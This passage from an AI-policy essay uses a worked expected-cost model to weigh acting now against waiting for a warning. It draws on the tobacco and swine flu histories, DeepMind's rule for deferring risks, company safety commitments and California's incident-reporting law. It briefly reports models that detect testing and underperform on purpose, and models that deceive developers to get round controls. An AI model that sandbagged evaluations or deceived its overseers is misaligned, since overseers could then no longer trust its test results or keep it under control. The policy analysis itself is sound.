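They expect developers to complain about the burden, and reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this. They consider the burden of registering a model unnecessarily "practically negligible". That is reasonable for a registration form but less so for an outside risk assessment, which takes skilled people away from other work. They also accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, which they would see as evidence-based policy working as intended.

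The two groups have since moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote that policy must help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that governments should speed this up when experts disagree. The groups still disagree about when governments should impose limits, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, before harm has occurred.

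### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a safeguard against an AI disaster:

- Requiring the safeguard costs C.
- The risk is real with probability p. If it is real and nobody acts, society loses D.
- The safeguard averts a share e of that loss.
- If the risk is real and the government waits, it has a probability w of getting a warning early enough to put the safeguard in place.

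A government that acts now pays C whether or not the risk is real. If it is real, society still loses the part of D that the safeguard cannot avert. The expected cost is:

C + p(1 − e)D

A government that waits pays nothing if the risk is not real. If the risk is real and a timely warning comes, it pays C at that point and society loses the same remaining part of D. If no timely warning comes, society loses all of D. The expected cost is:

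pw[C + (1 − e)D] + p(1 − w)D

Subtracting one from the other shows that acting now is better when:

p(1 − w)eD > C(1 − pw)

The left side is the loss that only early action would avert, and the right side is the spending the government can expect to save by waiting.

Suppose p = 0.05, e = 0.4, D = 1,000 and C = 5. If w is 0.5, the left side is 10 and the right side is about 4.9, so the government should act now. If w is 0.9, the left side is 2 and the right side is about 4.8, so it should wait. The answer changes when w is about 0.76. The estimated danger, the safeguard and its price are the same in both cases.

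With the same values for e, D and C, the probability that justifies acting now depends heavily on w:

| Chance of a timely warning if the risk is real | Act now if the risk is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 56% |

Someone who gives the disaster only a 2% chance but expects a timely warning one time in five should act now, while someone who gives it a 50% chance but is 99% sure of a timely warning should wait. Public arguments about AI risk are mostly about how likely disaster is, so two people can argue for years without finding out that they disagree about how likely a timely warning is.

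People who fear an irreversible loss of control put w close to zero for that danger, because humanity might not recover from the first disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important work gradually, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. Their view implies a high w, whatever they think of attempts to estimate p.

A warning is timely only if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. Somebody also has to act on it, and managers did not act on the warnings they received before Fukushima and Challenger. If a warning has a 90% chance of coming in time and officials have a 60% chance of acting on it, the chance of both, w, is 0.54, and on these numbers the government should act now.

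### Where the example misleads

All these probabilities are invented, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to guessed probabilities applies here. If experts' estimates of p range from 1% to 10% and w is 0.5, the threshold of 2.5% falls within that range and the formula cannot determine whether to act. It can still show whether better information about w, e or C would change the answer, and these are often easier to study than p.

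The example also assumes that the safeguard itself does no harm. But a filter that blocks questions about poisons will sometimes block a chemistry student or a worried parent. If such side effects add 6 to the safeguard's cost whenever it is in use, the total rises from 5 to 11. With w at 0.5, the right side becomes about 10.7, and the government should now wait.

The same money could prevent other harms. In the original case, with w at 0.5, spending 5 now saves about 10 compared with waiting. If an audit of biased welfare software also cost 5 and was certain to prevent harm worth 12, a government that could afford only one should choose the audit, and it could still buy the safeguard after a warning. This comparison puts both harms on a single scale, which people who argue from justice may reject.

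### Tobacco: waiting for proof

The history of the tobacco industry shows that waiting to act can do harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. In 1954, an American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The same year, cigarette companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the danger, though their own research confirmed it.

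In a 1964 report, the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." From 1966 cigarette companies had to print a warning on each pack, but only that smoking "may be hazardous". South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones. The companies kept fighting lawsuits until 1998, when the four largest agreed to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The Surgeon General's office later estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans in the 50 years after the 1964 report.

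S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of denial, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since Frances Kelsey's demand for better evidence kept thalidomide off the American market. In her case, the company that wanted to sell the drug had to provide the evidence, whereas with tobacco that burden was on the people who wanted to restrict the product.

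Tobacco is often used as an argument for acting on predictions, but smokers were already dying when the companies called for more proof. The case supports Casper and his colleagues' complaint about who controls the evidence much more than it supports acting against a harm nobody has seen. As with pandemics, a demonstrated harm did not guarantee a response. The California report also warns against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and AI Frontiers notes that some leading figures in AI publicise the risks themselves.

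### Swine flu: the epidemic that never came

The American government made the opposite mistake in 1976. That winter, a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The virus seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. According to later accounts, the experts involved privately estimated a 2% to 20% chance of another pandemic.

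In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began in October. By the middle of December, about 45 million people had been vaccinated, and nobody had found an outbreak beyond Fort Dix. But doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases in total. About thirty vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

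Preparing was reasonable, because even a 2% chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 would have justified spending a lot of money. In 1978 Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for treating ordering the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine, so officials had to order it early, but they could have stored it and started injections only if the disease spread.

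In the terms of the worked example, a stockpile raises w because it shortens the time between a warning and a working safeguard, so a later warning is still early enough. It also postpones the side effects until there is a better reason to accept them. The stockpile had a drawback too, because some people would have caught the virus before their injection if it had spread very fast. An AI company can do the same by building and testing a safeguard now and switching it on when the evidence is stronger.

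Smoking killed far more people than the swine flu vaccine did, but two famous cases are not enough to show that waiting is usually the worse mistake. An unnecessary ban on a useful technology could also do great harm.

### DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a rule for deciding which dangers its researchers should work on now. They recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy for most risks, in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems, and adds stricter safeguards aimed at those that appear. They think that regulating too early often backfires, and point to the deregulation of American airlines, which brought economic benefits without reducing safety.

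They make an exception for *severe harm*, meaning an incident that significantly harms humanity as a whole. A fatal self-driving car crash would not count. For severe harm they want precaution. Scientists on the atomic bomb project, for example, used theory to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, since they could not sensibly have waited to observe that harm and then mitigate it.

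Even among severe harms, DeepMind works now only on those that foreseeable improvements in AI could make possible, such as models that deceive their supervisors or help attackers. It defers work on the rest, including the dangers specific to superintelligence and to systems that edit their own internal connections, until researchers know more about the capabilities that would cause them. It does this because safeguards are much easier to design once someone knows how a capability will arise, which is also Ord's reason for postponing some work.

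The rule assumes that capabilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow steadily, so researchers would see a deferred danger coming. But steady progress can still be fast. If AI speeds up AI research, a step that used to take two years might take two months. Shah and his co-writers hope that AI will speed up safety research equally, but they admit that this is hard to predict. In the worked example's terms, they are betting on a high w for the risks they defer.

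Deferring a danger is sound policy only if someone keeps checking the reasons for deferring it. DeepMind has deferred *goal drift*, for example, which would occur if a model learned so much while in use that its goals changed. In April 2025 Shah and his co-writers thought models were still too poor at learning new concepts in this way. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% on its first version for DeepMind's own Gemini 3.1 Pro. This removes one of the reasons for deferring goal drift, so DeepMind ought to reconsider it, even though a high score on puzzles does not prove that the danger is near.

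### Promises that depend on measured capabilities

The leading AI companies' own safety frameworks contain *if-then commitments*, in which a test result triggers a precaution before anyone has been hurt. Bengio and his colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and report that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens at each threshold.

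Anthropic applied a low standard of evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. According to the California report, it did so because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Active Site's trial with novices was inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether novices made the safeguards necessary. A company can also withdraw a filter much more easily than a government can undo an injection.

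A company that waits for a test result to cross a threshold might also act too late. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and in experiments some have scored lower than they could have.

The promises are also voluntary, and companies can change them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and rewrote its policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

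The worked example shows why a company might do this. If one company pauses and its rivals do not, the pause averts much less of the danger. With w at 0.5, reducing e from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the left side from 10 to 2.5, which is less than the cost of acting. The same reasoning applies to every other company, so each might decline to pause even if all would prefer that everyone did. An industry-wide law could raise e again. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses now depends on how far ahead it is as well as on the test result.

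### Rules that first require information

A government that is unsure whether to require a safeguard can improve its chance of a warning by requiring companies to report problems. If a reporting rule costs 0.5 and raises w, the chance of a warning, from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected cost in the worked example is 35 for acting now, about 40 for waiting without the rule, and about 32.7 for waiting with it. This is the strongest argument for the process rules that Casper and his colleagues propose, and it works even for someone who thinks the danger is probably not real. It fails if the first disaster would come without any precursor to report.

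The California report recommends much the same approach. Newsom asked for it after he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. It takes no position on any particular bill, but it accepts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, not only observed harms. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous damage. Like Casado, it recommends judging AI by the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. Its practical proposals are mostly about information: disclosure by companies, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

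California adopted part of this in September 2025. Its new law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. The publishing duty applies before any harm occurs, but the reporting duty mostly applies afterwards, because three of the law's four types of incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers, under certain conditions, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, seems to count only if it meets those conditions. A reporting system meant to give early warning should cover many more precursors, as the one for American nuclear plants does.

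Illinois added a law on audits in 2026. When the California report came out, Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and have outsiders audit them every year. Such audits go further than disclosure because an outsider checks whether the company keeps its promises, and can do so before anything has gone wrong. But an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own protocol cannot make a weak protocol stronger.

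Bengio and his colleagues think it is too early to know how useful the new transparency and reporting rules will be. Their usefulness depends largely on whether the people who receive reports have the authority and the will to act on them. OpenAI's staff, for example, received an alarm before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue.
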